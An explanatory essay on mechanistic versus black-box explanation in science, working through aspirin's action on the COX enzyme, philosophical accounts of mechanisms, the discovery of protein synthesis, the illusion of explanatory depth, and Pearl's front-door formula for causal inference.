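# Mechanistic and Black-Box Explanation: Showing How a System Works, and Why the Standard for a Mechanism Changes

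## Two ways to explain a system: by its workings or by its inputs and outputs

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system and the steps by which they produce its behavior. A black-box account describes only the relation between the system's inputs and outputs. Scientists use both, often for the same system, and philosophers disagree about how much a black-box account can explain and how much inner detail a mechanistic explanation needs.

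Aspirin makes a good first case, because doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

### Aspirin before and after 1971

In 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made aspirin by attaching an acetyl group (a small cluster of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms) to salicylic acid, an older remedy for rheumatism. Pharmacologists had learned a good deal about the drug's effects before 1971, as *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (Vane and Botting, 2003) describes. It relieved mild and moderate pain but not severe pain, and in laboratory animals it worked where there was already inflammation but not against the brief pain of a pinched tail.

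All of that is an input-output account. It relates inputs (the drug, the kind of pain) to outputs (relief or no relief) and leaves out everything in between. A doctor can prescribe the drug based on this account.

Aspirin-like drugs inhibit many enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, and researchers have at various times used most of these effects to explain how the drugs work. Vane and Botting give three reasons why these explanations failed. Most of the effects required more of the drug than a patient's blood normally contains. How strongly a drug inhibited a given enzyme did not match how strongly it reduced inflammation. And nobody could convincingly explain why inhibiting any of these enzymes should reduce pain, fever and swelling.

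The British pharmacologist John Vane found the step while he and Priscilla Piper were studying what guinea-pig lungs release during a severe allergic reaction. The lungs released hormone-like substances called prostaglandins, and aspirin reduced the amount. Vane realised that the lungs gave off far more prostaglandin than they had contained at the start, so they had to be making more, and aspirin might be stopping them. He broke up guinea-pig lung tissue, spun out the debris, added arachidonic acid (the fatty acid from which the body makes prostaglandins) and measured how much prostaglandin formed in half an hour. Vane (1971) reported in *Inhibition of Prostaglandin Synthesis as a Mechanism of Action for Aspirin-Like Drugs* that aspirin, indomethacin and sodium salicylate all reduced production, with larger reductions at higher doses. Morphine, which relieves pain in a different way, had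 little or no effect.

Results from ground-up lung may not hold in people, but two other researchers, Smith and Willis, took blood from three colleagues before and an hour after each swallowed 600 milligrams of aspirin. Their platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, released much less prostaglandin afterwards. Earlier evidence also showed that prostaglandins cause fever in several species and that injecting them into the skin produces something like inflammation. Together, these findings gave a chain in which aspirin inhibits an enzyme, the tissue makes less prostaglandin, and pain, fever and swelling go down. The last step was the least certain in 1971, and Vane and Botting write only of "grounds for speculating" about it at that date. But the chain also accounted for aspirin's known damage to the stomach lining, which some prostaglandins protect.

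Saying that aspirin "inhibits an enzyme" was itself a black-box explanation, and chemists next worked out how the inhibition happens. Biochemists isolated the enzyme, cyclooxygenase or COX, in 1976. Schneider and Brash (2026), in *Unusual and atypical cyclooxygenase reactions*, describe how aspirin transfers its acetyl group to one of the enzyme's amino acids, serine 530. This amino acid lines the channel along which arachidonic acid travels, opposite the amino acid that starts the reaction. In one form of the enzyme, COX-1, the added group keeps arachidonic acid out, so production stops. Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995), in *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure*, confirmed this with X-rays. They treated COX-1 with a close chemical relative of aspirin and found that the channel was blocked but the enzyme had otherwise kept its shape.

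COX-2, a form that researchers discovered about twenty years after Vane's paper, has a roomier channel, and when acetylated it keeps working but makes a different product instead of prostaglandins. Many studies have investigated how COX controls where oxygen attaches, with or without the acetyl group. In Vane's own experiment, sodium salicylate also reduced prostaglandin production, though less than the other two drugs, and it has no acetyl group to transfer. Acetylation therefore explains what aspirin does to the enzyme, but it cannot be how every aspirin-like drug works.

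### Elster's chains and gaps

In *Explaining Technical Change*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1983) set out the main methods of scientific explanation, then applied them to rival theories of how people invent and modify tools. In his view, a mechanism is an unbroken chain of causal or intentional links, each a step by which one state or event brings about the next. A black box is a gap in the chain, where nobody can say how one stage brings about the next.

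Elster includes the word "intentional" because he was writing about people. An intentional link runs through an agent's beliefs, desires or goals to an action. When a woman with a headache wants it to stop, believes that aspirin will stop it, and swallows a tablet, the links are intentional. The links from the tablet to the relief are causal, and any beliefs she has about enzymes don't affect what happens at serine 530. Elster counts both kinds of link as mechanism, as long as the chain has no gap.

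By his definition, "black box" describes what people know about a system. People learned more about aspirin in 1971, but the drug itself did not change. The definition also allows one black box to contain another, as "relieves pain" contained "inhibits an enzyme", so whether a chain looks unbroken depends partly on how closely people want to look.

### The minimal definition of a mechanism

The New Mechanism, a movement in philosophy, grew out of programmes in the history and philosophy of science at the universities of Chicago and Pittsburgh in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Its philosophers drew mostly on biology, where researchers talk constantly about mechanisms but hardly ever about laws. From 1996 onwards they proposed several competing definitions of a mechanism. Stuart Glennan and others eventually settled on a "minimal"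 definition that most of them could accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it.

A mechanistic explanation has four elements. The phenomenon is the event, regularity or capacity to be explained, which in the aspirin case is the relief of pain after a dose. The parts include the drug, the enzyme, arachidonic acid and the prostaglandins. The activities are what the parts do: aspirin transfers a group of atoms, called an acetyl group, to the enzyme, the group obstructs a channel, and the enzyme converts one molecule into another when nothing obstructs it. The organisation is how the parts are arranged in space, time and causal order. For example, an acetyl group on the outside of the enzyme, far from the channel, could not block it in this way.

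A mechanism differs from a heap in that it depends on how its parts are organised. The mass of a sand pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, regardless of where each grain lies. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, use the heart as a contrasting example. Its four chambers contract and relax, and its four valves stop blood from flowing backwards. It pumps only because these parts are in the right places and act at the right times, and it would move very little blood if all the muscle contracted at once.

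The minimal definition does not require a mechanism to work regularly or to have a function, as some earlier versions did. A process can therefore count even if it happens only once or serves no purpose. Elster's intentional links are harder to fit under this definition. The New Mechanists generally hold that the relation between a reason and a conclusion is logical and therefore not a mechanism, though mechanisms in the brain make reasoning possible. Many of them hope to bring explanations by goals and beliefs under a broadly causal view, while others think such explanations do something different.

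The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms lists things that are not mechanisms, in answer to some critics' complaint that after so many concessions nearly everything counts as one. The list consists of correlations, mere sequences (Wednesday follows Tuesday, but Tuesday doesn't cause it), static arrangements such as a finished jigsaw, and fundamental laws, which by definition have no mechanism beneath them. That seems a sufficient answer for the contrast at issue here, since a bare table of inputs and outputs falls outside the definition however accurate it is.

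### Phenomenal models, and two questions about one balloon

The philosophers Craver and Kaplan, whose definition the same entry quotes, call a model of a mechanism "phenomenal" if it describes the inputs, the outputs and whatever modulates them, but not the relevant causal structure inside. "Phenomenal" here means "confined to the phenomenon". The term doesn't imply that a model is good or bad, and a phenomenal model can be extremely precise.

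The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. If the absolute temperature doubles while the pressure and the amount of gas stay fixed, the volume doubles. An engineer can design with this equation without thinking about molecules, which do not appear in it.

Whether the law explains why a balloon swells when someone warms it depends on the question. Someone may want to know why this balloon is bigger than it was ten minutes ago, and "Somebody put it near the radiator" is a good answer. It places the swelling in its causal history, and philosophers call this kind of explanation etiological, after the medical word for the study of causes. Such an explanation can be informative without describing a system's inner workings. Smoking explains many cases of lung cancer in this sense, and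 a doctor can say so without describing what smoke does to a cell.

But someone else may want to know what it is about a gas that makes it expand when heated. They are asking for a constitutive explanation, which explains what a system does by its inner make-up. Mentioning the radiator doesn't answer this question, and neither does citing the gas law, which only restates in general form what puzzled them. The answer has to mention the gas's molecules, which move faster on average when the gas is warmer and strike the skin of the balloon harder.

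The distinction clears up much of the apparent disagreement over whether input-output accounts explain anything, because the two sides may have different questions in mind. An etiological explanation can name just one cause that made the difference, but a constitutive explanation has to describe inner structure, because that is what the questioner asked about. Elster demands an unbroken chain, with all the intermediate steps, even when the subject is causal history, which is more than an etiological question requires. One reason to want those steps anyway is that knowing the mechanism helps people judge whether a supposed cause is really a cause.

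### Why deriving a result does not explain it

For much of the twentieth century, the leading theory of explanation was the covering-law model, which required neither parts nor causes. It is also called the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law. Carl Hempel gave the most influential statement of it, first in 1942 and then with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. On this model, an explanation is an argument whose premises are one or more laws of nature and the particular conditions of the case, and whose conclusion states what is to be explained. The explanation is complete if the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them.

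The model is appealing because it shows that anyone who knew the laws and the conditions beforehand would have expected the event. But it also treats explanation and prediction as the same kind of argument, which causes problems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the two classic counterexamples.

A flagpole ten metres tall casts a shadow ten metres long when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the derivation seems to explain the length. We can also use the same laws to derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun. This second argument is just as valid, but nobody would accept it as the reason why the pole is ten metres tall, since whoever made the pole set its height.

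The problem in the barometer case is a shared cause. A sharp fall in the reading regularly comes before a storm. If we treat that regularity as a law, we can deduce from today's reading that a storm will come. But the reading doesn't help cause the storm. A drop in air pressure moves the needle and also helps cause the storm, so jamming the needle would not prevent the storm.

A defender of the model might reply that the barometer rule is only a reliable pattern, not a real law. That is a fair reply, although the model has never had a good way to tell laws from patterns. But it doesn't address the flagpole case, where the optics and geometry are sound. Both derivations leave out causation. We can derive a cause from its effect, or one effect from another effect of the same cause, but neither kind of derivation explains why the derived event happened.

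Deriving a fact from a law can also fail to answer a constitutive question. Bechtel and Abrahamsen discuss a rule about how cells use oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that stores energy from food. The rule is that in the last phase of the process, the ratio of oxygen consumed to ATP produced does not exceed one to three. Even if this rule is a law, a biologist who used it to derive the limit for a particular cell would still not know why the limit exists. It exists because the main ATP-making step occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends with the formation of water.

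None of this makes derivation useless. The gas law itself follows from a picture of what gases are made of, and the argument is short. Take a cubic box with sides of length L, holding N molecules of mass m, and ignore collisions between the molecules. A molecule that approaches one wall at speed u bounces straight back from it, which gives the wall a push of 2mu. It has to cross the box and return before it hits the same wall again, which takes a time of 2L/u. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mu divided by 2L/u, or mu²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure:

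P = Nm × (average of u²) / V, where V = L³.

The molecules are equally likely to move in any direction, so the average of u² is one third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. Therefore PV = Nm × (average of v²) / 3. The absolute temperature of such a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, ½mv², so PV is proportional to T, as in the gas law.

Hempel could have claimed this argument as a success for his model, since it is a derivation from laws. But its symbols stand for different kinds of things from those in the reversed flagpole argument or the gas law alone. Kaplan and Craver turned this difference into a test for models in neuroscience. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the real mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations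 among those parts. In the argument about the box, m and u are properties of molecules, and 2mu is the push that one molecule gives to a wall. A model can pass the test without including every detail. The derivation leaves out the constant collisions between real molecules and still gives a constitutive explanation of the gas law.

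## Chains of steps and the gaps in them

The mechanism of gas pressure involves little more than molecules crossing a box, hitting the walls and bouncing back. Most mechanisms have many different steps, and people who describe them often leave some out, sometimes without noticing.

### Smaller units and shorter times

In his 1983 book, Elster gave mechanisms two roles. A mechanism takes an explanation from larger units to smaller ones, such as from societies to individuals or from molecules to atoms. It also shortens the time between a cause and the effect it explains. The two often go together. "Aspirin relieves pain" connects a person swallowing a tablet with that person feeling better half an hour later. The explanation involving the enzyme is about molecules, and aspirin disables a single enzyme molecule in much less than half an hour.

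Elster calls shortening the time between cause and effect the more fundamental job, and his definition of a mechanism suggests why. A chain of causes runs through time, so a gap in it is usually a period in which nobody can say what caused what. Smaller units don't fill that gap by themselves. Suppose a historian blames a revolution on a famine ten years earlier, then restates the claim by saying that particular peasants went hungry and rebelled ten years later. The new version still doesn't explain what happened in between. To fill the gap, the historian might describe how villages fell into debt, lost their common land and then faced a new tax. Those steps shorten the time between cause and effect, even though villages are larger units than individual peasants.

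This ranking suits etiological explanations, which give a causal history, better than constitutive ones, which describe what something consists of. A gas presses on its container at the same time as its molecules strike the walls, so there is no delay to shorten. Explaining what the pressure consists of requires moving to smaller units, in this case the molecules.

### Local causality and hysteresis

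The demand for shorter steps rests on a principle called local causality, which says that a cause acts only on what is next to it in space and time. If the principle is true, a famine cannot directly cause something ten years later, just as a hand cannot push a door from across a room. A claim that one event caused a distant one must then summarize a series of shorter steps. Those steps must exist even if nobody knows what they are, so scientists have a reason to look for them.

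Physicists have not always accepted local causality. In Newton's law of gravity, the sun pulls on the earth with nothing in between. The principle is also hard to satisfy exactly. If time is continuous, there is always another moment between any two, so every finite list of steps leaves something out. In practice, people call a chain unbroken when they understand how each step brings about the next.

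Hysteresis looks like an exception to local causality. A system shows hysteresis when its behavior depends on its past conditions as well as its present ones. Take two iron nails lying side by side, far from any magnet. One attracts pins because somebody stroked it with a magnet last week, and the other does not. A physicist could write

M(now) = f(H(now), H(last week)),

where M is how strongly the nail is magnetised and H is the magnetic field around it. The formula may predict M very well. But taken literally, it has last week's field acting on today's nail.

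The nail in fact carries a trace of last week. Iron consists of tiny regions called domains, each magnetised in one direction, and the magnet left more of them pointing the same way. If S stands for the arrangement of the domains, the physicist can write instead

M(now) = g(H(now), S(now)),

where S at each moment depends on S and H just before. Once S is known, last week's field adds no information. Elster draws the general lesson that a model cites the distant past when nobody knows the past's present trace. We say that a woman fears dogs because one bit her when she was five, since we can't point to whatever the bite left in her brain.

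The two formulas also give different predictions. Heating the stroked nail until it glows and letting it cool away from any magnet makes the domains lose their common direction, so the nail stops attracting pins. The heating doesn't change what the field was last week, so the formula that uses that field now gives the wrong answer, while the formula with S gives the right one.

### The missing arrow

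Elster describes a gap mainly in terms of time, but Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) locate it elsewhere in *Thinking about Mechanisms*. They studied molecular biology and neurobiology, and define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain end from certain starting conditions. Entities are the parts, such as molecules and cells, and scientists usually name activities with verbs, such as "bind", "bend" or "open".

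Suppose a mechanism runs A → B → C. "Thinking about Mechanisms" describes the connection between the stages as "productive continuity": each stage produces the next through an activity, which the arrow represents. If nobody can say which activity takes A to B, an arrow is missing and the explanation has a gap, even if B follows A within a millionth of a second. A biologist who has timed every stage of a reaction may still not know what the molecules do to each other.

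Machamer and colleagues also avoid the words "input" and "output", because much of what determines a mechanism's next step never enters it from outside. For example, the shape of the channel in the COX enzyme helps to explain why aspirin can block it, but a black-box list of inputs would omit that shape because it is already part of the enzyme.

Scientists rarely write out every stage of a mechanism, and they may or may not know the details they leave out. A mechanism schema is an abstract description that scientists can fill in with known parts and activities. James Watson's diagram of how cells use genes, DNA → RNA → protein, is now a schema, because biologists can explain both arrows in detail. A mechanism sketch has stages that nobody can yet fill in. The two may look identical on paper, and a sketch can become a schema when scientists learn the missing details, even if the diagram stays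 the same.

A schema's level of detail does not determine how widely it applies. Watson's diagram holds for most protein synthesis in most species. In some viruses the sequence is RNA → protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. These versions are equally abstract, but they cover far fewer cases.

Causes that work by removing an obstacle are hard to draw with arrows of this kind. Aspirin, for example, harms the stomach by reducing the prostaglandins that protect its lining from acid. Philosophers call this double prevention, because aspirin prevents something that would have prevented the damage. Nothing passes from the drug to the damaged lining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases are a problem for the view that a cause must transmit a physical quantity, such as momentum or energy, to its effect. Machamer and colleagues require an activity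 rather than transmission, but failing to protect something hardly counts as an activity.

One way to avoid a gap is to draw the chain from the acid to the damage and describe aspirin as what removed the barrier. But aspirin then counts as a cause because the damage would not have happened without it, not because it did anything to the stomach lining. A chain that shows only how each step produces the next leaves out that kind of fact.

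### Filler words

A sketch can look like a schema when a vague filler verb replaces the name of a specific activity. A textbook may state that a brain region "processes" memories, or that a gene "regulates" growth. Both sentences seem to describe a mechanism because they name a part and something it does. But "regulates" would be equally true if the gene's protein made cells divide faster, made them divide more slowly or blocked a hormone.

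Machamer and colleagues make the same complaint about "cause" and "interact". They follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in 1971 that "cause" is a very general word that gets its content from more specific verbs such as "scrape", "push", "carry" and "burn". They add that, strictly speaking, something penicillin does cures pneumonia, not penicillin itself. "Penicillin causes recovery" becomes part of a description of a mechanism when someone adds that the drug stops bacteria from building their cell walls.

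Some filler only repeats the observation it is supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a "hallucinogenic virtue". "The gene regulates growth" can be just as empty if the only evidence is that plants without the gene grow to a different height.

The same words are harmless when somebody can spell out the steps they stand for. "Transcription" is shorthand for the many steps by which a cell copies DNA into RNA, and biologists know those steps well. "Inhibits" went from filler to shorthand once chemists worked out what aspirin does to the enzyme. So a reader can't tell from the word alone whether there is a gap, and has to ask what steps it stands for.

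### Protein synthesis, from 1953 to messenger RNA

Machamer and colleagues show how biologists closed one gap. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty kinds, and their order largely determines what the protein does. An account of how cells make proteins therefore has to explain both how the amino acids join together and how they get into the right order. In the early 1950s, biochemists were working on the joining and molecular biologists on the order.

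The biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis in 1953. In it, the cell makes ATP and uses its energy to activate amino acids so that they can join. The activated amino acids then enter the growing protein at particles called microsomes. Biologists later found that these were ribosomes, the cell's protein-making bodies, with other pieces of the cell attached. No step in the diagram determines the order of the amino acids. The diagram also contains no DNA or RNA, although biochemists knew that microsomes contained RNA.

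Zamecnik knew that something was missing. In a 1999 letter he recalled that his group had seen since 1944 that DNA must have a role. They had also learned in 1949, from Frederick Sanger's work, that the amino acids in a protein do not follow a simple repeating pattern. A few enzymes acting in turn might have been enough to produce a repeating pattern, but an irregular sequence meant that something in the cell had to specify the amino acid at every position.

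Watson's diagram of February 1954 linked DNA, RNA and protein, and it came with a proposal for how amino acids are put in order. The physicist George Gamow had suggested that amino acids fit into "holes" in the DNA double helix, the grooves between its strands. Watson knew of biochemical evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, not directly on DNA, so he moved the holes to RNA. The bases, the four kinds of chemical unit whose sequence carries genetic information, would give each hole its shape. Each kind of amino acid would fit into matching holes, and neighboring amino acids would then bond. But Watson's diagram, unlike Zamecnik's, showed no source of energy for those bonds.

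The holes hypothesis explained how the order could arise, and it agreed with the evidence of the time. Then in 1958 Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin reported that the bases in DNA varied greatly from one species to another, while those in RNA varied little. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes. If ribosomal RNA was so similar across species, it was unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes to make all their proteins.

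Strictly, this result counted only against ribosomal RNA as the source of the order, since amino acids might still have dropped into holes in some other RNA. Francis Crick supplied the other half of the solution by considering which activity suited the bases. He saw that they could readily form hydrogen bonds, the weak electrical attractions that also hold the two strands of DNA together. Amino acids could not pair with bases in this way by themselves, so Crick proposed that small RNA molecules carry them, each with bases of its own that can pair with others. These carriers are now called transfer RNAs.

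The remaining part was messenger RNA, which biologists identified in 1961. It is a copy of a stretch of DNA, and it passes through the ribosome three bases at a time. The messenger bases A, U and G, for example, form hydrogen bonds with the bases U, A and C on a transfer RNA carrying the amino acid methionine. The next three bases bind the next transfer RNA, and the ribosome holds the two amino acids in position while they bond. The messenger determines the order of the amino acids, so the ribosome can be much the same in every species. Hydrogen bonding was the activity missing from Zamecnik's diagram, and it replaced the shape-fitting in Watson's.

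Shape still had a smaller part in the account. Each amino acid must be attached to the right transfer RNA, and the enzymes that do this select the amino acid partly by how it fits into a pocket on their surface.

The episode shows that a chain without gaps can still be wrong. Watson's hypothesis included an activity that put the amino acids in order, which Zamecnik's diagram lacked, yet later work kept most of the diagram and rejected Watson's holes. Machamer and colleagues accept this. In their view, an explanation makes a phenomenon intelligible by showing how it could come about, and Watson's hypothesis did that for protein synthesis. Experiments are needed to find out whether cells work that way.

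### When finer steps overturn a causal claim

Filling a gap sometimes shows that the supposed cause was not a cause. Elster (2015), in *Mechanisms*, describes two ways this can happen. He now uses "causal chain" for what he called a mechanism in 1983, because he has narrowed the meaning of "mechanism".

Heavy smokers get lung cancer much more often than other people. Smoking might cause the cancer, or the two might have a common cause in genes that make people prone to both nicotine addiction and cancer. To see how misleading the second case could be, suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 people carry such a gene. Of the carriers, 80 percent smoke and 10 percent get cancer. Of the other 8,000, 20 percent smoke and 1 percent get cancer. Within each group, smokers and nonsmokers get cancer at the same rate.

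This gives 3,200 smokers, half of them carriers. Of the smokers, 176 (5.5 percent) get cancer, compared with 104 (about 1.5 percent) of the 6,800 non-smokers. Smokers get cancer more than three times as often, although smoking has no effect on cancer in this imaginary population.

Elster writes that to establish smoking as the cause, we have to show a chain of physiological steps from heavy smoking to cancer. In the imaginary population nobody could find such a chain, because smoke would not cause tumours there. In real lungs, chemicals in smoke damage the DNA of cells. Such a chain is strong evidence for a cause, but Elster overstates the need for it, because researchers can also compare smokers and non-smokers who carry the same genes. In the imaginary population, that comparison would show no difference in cancer rates.

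The other possibility is that a different cause produces the outcome first. Suppose that a certain disease always kills within a year, and that a man who falls ill with it in January dies in a car crash in June. From the law and the diagnosis, both of which are true, we can deduce that he would be dead within a year. The disease made his death in that time certain but did not cause it, because the crash killed him first. Elster uses cases like this against the covering-law model, which treats such a deduction as an explanation.

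A yearly record shows only an illness and a death, so it can't separate the two causes. A daily record can, because it shows that the disease had not yet damaged any vital organ in June and that fatal bleeding followed the collision within minutes. Only the chain from the crash reaches the death. The record has to be detailed enough to show which chain was completed, but it doesn't need detail at the level of cells or seconds.

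### Why people overlook the gaps

People are poor judges of how complete their own chains of steps are. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation with a causal chain connecting the steps, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding again.

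The ratings fell. Later researchers used two of the studies to estimate the fall at 0.49 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average rating afterwards would have been at about the 31st percentile before. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

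Other researchers have found the illusion in children and in people's understanding of government policies. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Feeling powerful had only a small effect on the illusion, though they had expected it to make the illusion worse. Gaviria and Corredor tested 255 Colombian students on events in their country's history. Making the students memorise patterns while they gave their first ratings did not directly change the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory task tended to overrate themselves more, but this result is exploratory and needs a further test.

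The usual explanation is that people mistake recognising a thing's general causal pattern for knowing its steps. Someone who knows that a zipper's slider forces two rows of teeth together knows part of the mechanism. They may not notice, until asked to write it out, that this part doesn't explain why the teeth stay locked after the slider has passed.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another reading of the ratings, that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. People who give a high first rating could therefore be honestly rating how well they can operate the device. Rozenblit and Keil's training on the scale should have reduced that confusion but may not have removed it. Under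 either reading, people who can use a device tend to rate their understanding of its mechanism higher before they try to explain it than afterward.

Education may shift the illusion to a person's own field rather than eliminate it. In a study that Gaviria and Corredor cite, graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday matters such as how wifi works. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have the same problem in their research. That argument extrapolates from experiments on ordinary people, who don't regularly have to explain their work to critics as scientists do. But critics trained in the same field may use the same filler words, such as "regulates", and not ask what they mean.

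## Testing whether a proposed step is real

An experiment can expose a mistaken step that a scientist and all her critics have overlooked. Suppose she proposes that X affects Y through M, written X → M → Y. M is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. When aspirin lowers a fever, X is the dose, M is the amount of prostaglandin in the body, and Y is the patient's temperature.

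If she is right, M should change when somebody changes X. Smith and Willis saw this when colleagues took aspirin and the colleagues' platelets released less prostaglandin. Y should also change when somebody changes M directly, and prostaglandins do cause fever in animals that have had no aspirin. Finally, once we know M, also knowing X should not help us predict Y. Among patients with the same prostaglandin level, those who took aspirin should be no cooler on average than those who didn't.

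The last prediction is the least reliable. It fails if aspirin also lowers temperature by a second route, but it can also fail if the laboratory measures prostaglandin badly. Two patients with the same reading may then have different levels, so knowing who took aspirin will still help to predict who is cooler.

The prediction can also come true when the chain is wrong. If M caused both X and Y, X would again tell us nothing more about Y once we knew M. Merely observing the three variables cannot rule this out, but assigning X by a coin toss does, because then only the coin affects X.

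### The causal chain problem

Baumgartner, in *The Causal Chain Problem*, shows that this ambiguity is just as great when the data are perfectly clean. He considers deterministic chains, in which each step always brings about the next under the conditions of the study.

One of his examples is a car whose engine starts only if somebody turns the key or short-circuits the ignition cable. The wheels turn whenever the engine runs or somebody pushes the car. His other example is a city with two power stations, either of which can supply two houses. The second house also has a generator.

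| | Car | City |
|---|---|---|
| A | Somebody turns the key | Station 1 is running |
| B | Somebody short-circuits the cable | Station 2 is running |
| C | The engine runs | The first house has power |
| D | Somebody pushes the car | The generator is running |
| E | The wheels turn | The second house has power |

In the car, C happens exactly when A or B does, and E happens exactly when C or D does. This is a chain in which the engine turns the wheels. In the city, C also happens exactly when A or B does, but E happens exactly when A, B or D does. The two houses share a common cause, and what happens in the first has no effect on the second.

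But "C" is true exactly when "A or B" is true, so either can replace the other, and the two descriptions are logically equivalent. The same eight of the 32 conceivable combinations of the five events can occur in the car and in the city. The substitution works for every deterministic chain. A record of which events occur together, however long, can't by itself show that the engine turns the wheels.

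People know more about cars than such a record contains, so Baumgartner considers what else might settle the matter. Timing doesn't, because although the engine starts before the wheels turn, power also reaches one house before the other if its cable is shorter. Closeness doesn't either, because an engineer could put the ignition lock on a hubcap, right beside the wheel, and the key would still work through the engine. Even the flow of energy doesn't settle it, although energy passes from the engine to the wheels and none passes between the houses. A meter that detects the flow adds another event to the record, and a common-cause structure fits the longer record too.

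The best test of a proposed step is an intervention, which is a change made to one variable from outside to see what else changes. Under the philosopher James Woodward's definition, an intervention on C to test its effect on E can affect E only through C. Suppose a mechanic starts the engine with jump leads and the wheels turn. For this to show that the engine turns the wheels, the jump leads must not turn them some other way. The mechanic knows that they don't, but this is causal knowledge she had before the experiment. Baumgartner concludes that evidence for a deterministic chain always depends on some such assumption. Evidence against one is easier to get. If the engine runs and the wheels stay still, with everything else as before, the chain is wrong.

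He also gives a reason to prefer the chain in cases like the car. If the engine turns the wheels, every new way of starting the engine should turn them too. The common-cause account doesn't predict this, and in the city the pattern breaks as soon as the first house gets its own generator. Someone who holds that account of the car has to add another direct connection to the wheels for jump leads, another for a hand crank, and so on. The account remains possible, but each addition makes it less believable.

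Unreliable parts can also help. If the wheels never turn when the key fails to start the engine, the key probably has no separate route to the wheels. With this kind of noise, the chain and the common cause produce different patterns in the data. Baumgartner leaves open whether researchers should sometimes prefer noisy data for that reason.

### The front-door formula

Knowing a mediator can also help researchers measure how much one thing affects another. Comparing smokers and non-smokers who carry the same gene, as in the earlier example, works only if researchers know which gene matters. In 1995 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a way to manage without that knowledge, called the front-door criterion. In the notation that he later made standard, his formula is

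P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

The left side is the probability of outcome y if we set X to x for everyone, rather than just observing people who already have that value. On the right, P(m | x) is how often each value m of M occurs among people with X = x. The second sum is how often y occurs with that value of M at each value x′ of X, averaged according to how common each x′ is in the population. This averaging keeps differences in X from being mistaken for effects of M.

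*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) restates the three conditions. Every route by which X affects Y must pass through M. No hidden cause may affect both X and M. Once we hold X fixed, no hidden cause may connect M with Y.

A case with straight-line relationships shows why this works. Let U be a hidden cause of both X and Y:

X = U + e
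M = 0.5X + n
Y = 0.8M + U

Here e and n are random noise. U, e and n are independent, and U and e each have variance 1. If somebody raises X by one unit, M rises by 0.5 and Y rises by 0.8 × 0.5, so the true effect of X on Y is 0.4.

A researcher who only compares people with different values of X gets a much larger number. The variance of X is 2 and its covariance with U is 1, so people whose X is one unit higher have a U that is 0.5 higher on average. The higher U adds 0.5 to their Y, which raises the slope of Y on X to 0.9.

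Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, explain how to apply Pearl's idea with ordinary regression, which fits a slope for each variable while holding the others fixed. The researcher first regresses M on X and gets 0.5, which is correct because U affects M only through X. She then regresses Y on M and X together. Among people with the same X, M differs only because of n, which is unrelated to U, so the slope for M is also correct, at 0.8. Multiplying the two slopes gives 0.4 without her having to measure U.

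The second regression also gives X a slope of 0.5, although X affects Y only through M, because X carries information about U, which affects Y. So X can help predict Y even when we know M and the chain is exactly right. Leaving X out would still be a mistake. If n has variance 0.5, regressing Y on M alone gives a slope of 1.3, and the product comes to 0.65.

Without the noise in M, M would be exactly half of X, and no regression could separate their effects. For yes-or-no variables, the data must likewise include people with and without X at each value of M.

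Few real cases meet all these conditions. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the front-door criterion as rarely applied in empirical research and virtually absent from the social sciences. In Pearl's usual example, X is smoking, M is tar in the lungs and Y is cancer. Critics reply that smoke may also cause cancer by routes other than tar, which would break one condition, and that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer, which would break another.

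Bellemare and his co-authors found a more convincing case in ride-hailing. Passengers who agree to share an Uber or Lyft with strangers tip less. Once a passenger has agreed, whether she actually shares depends largely on whether someone nearby is going the same way. They compared trips on the same route, in the same two-hour period and at the same full fare, with agreeing as X, sharing as M and the tip as Y. Most of the difference in tips came from the kind of people who agree to share, and little came from sharing itself. Passengers who don't agree never share, so the estimated effect of sharing applies only to those who do agree.

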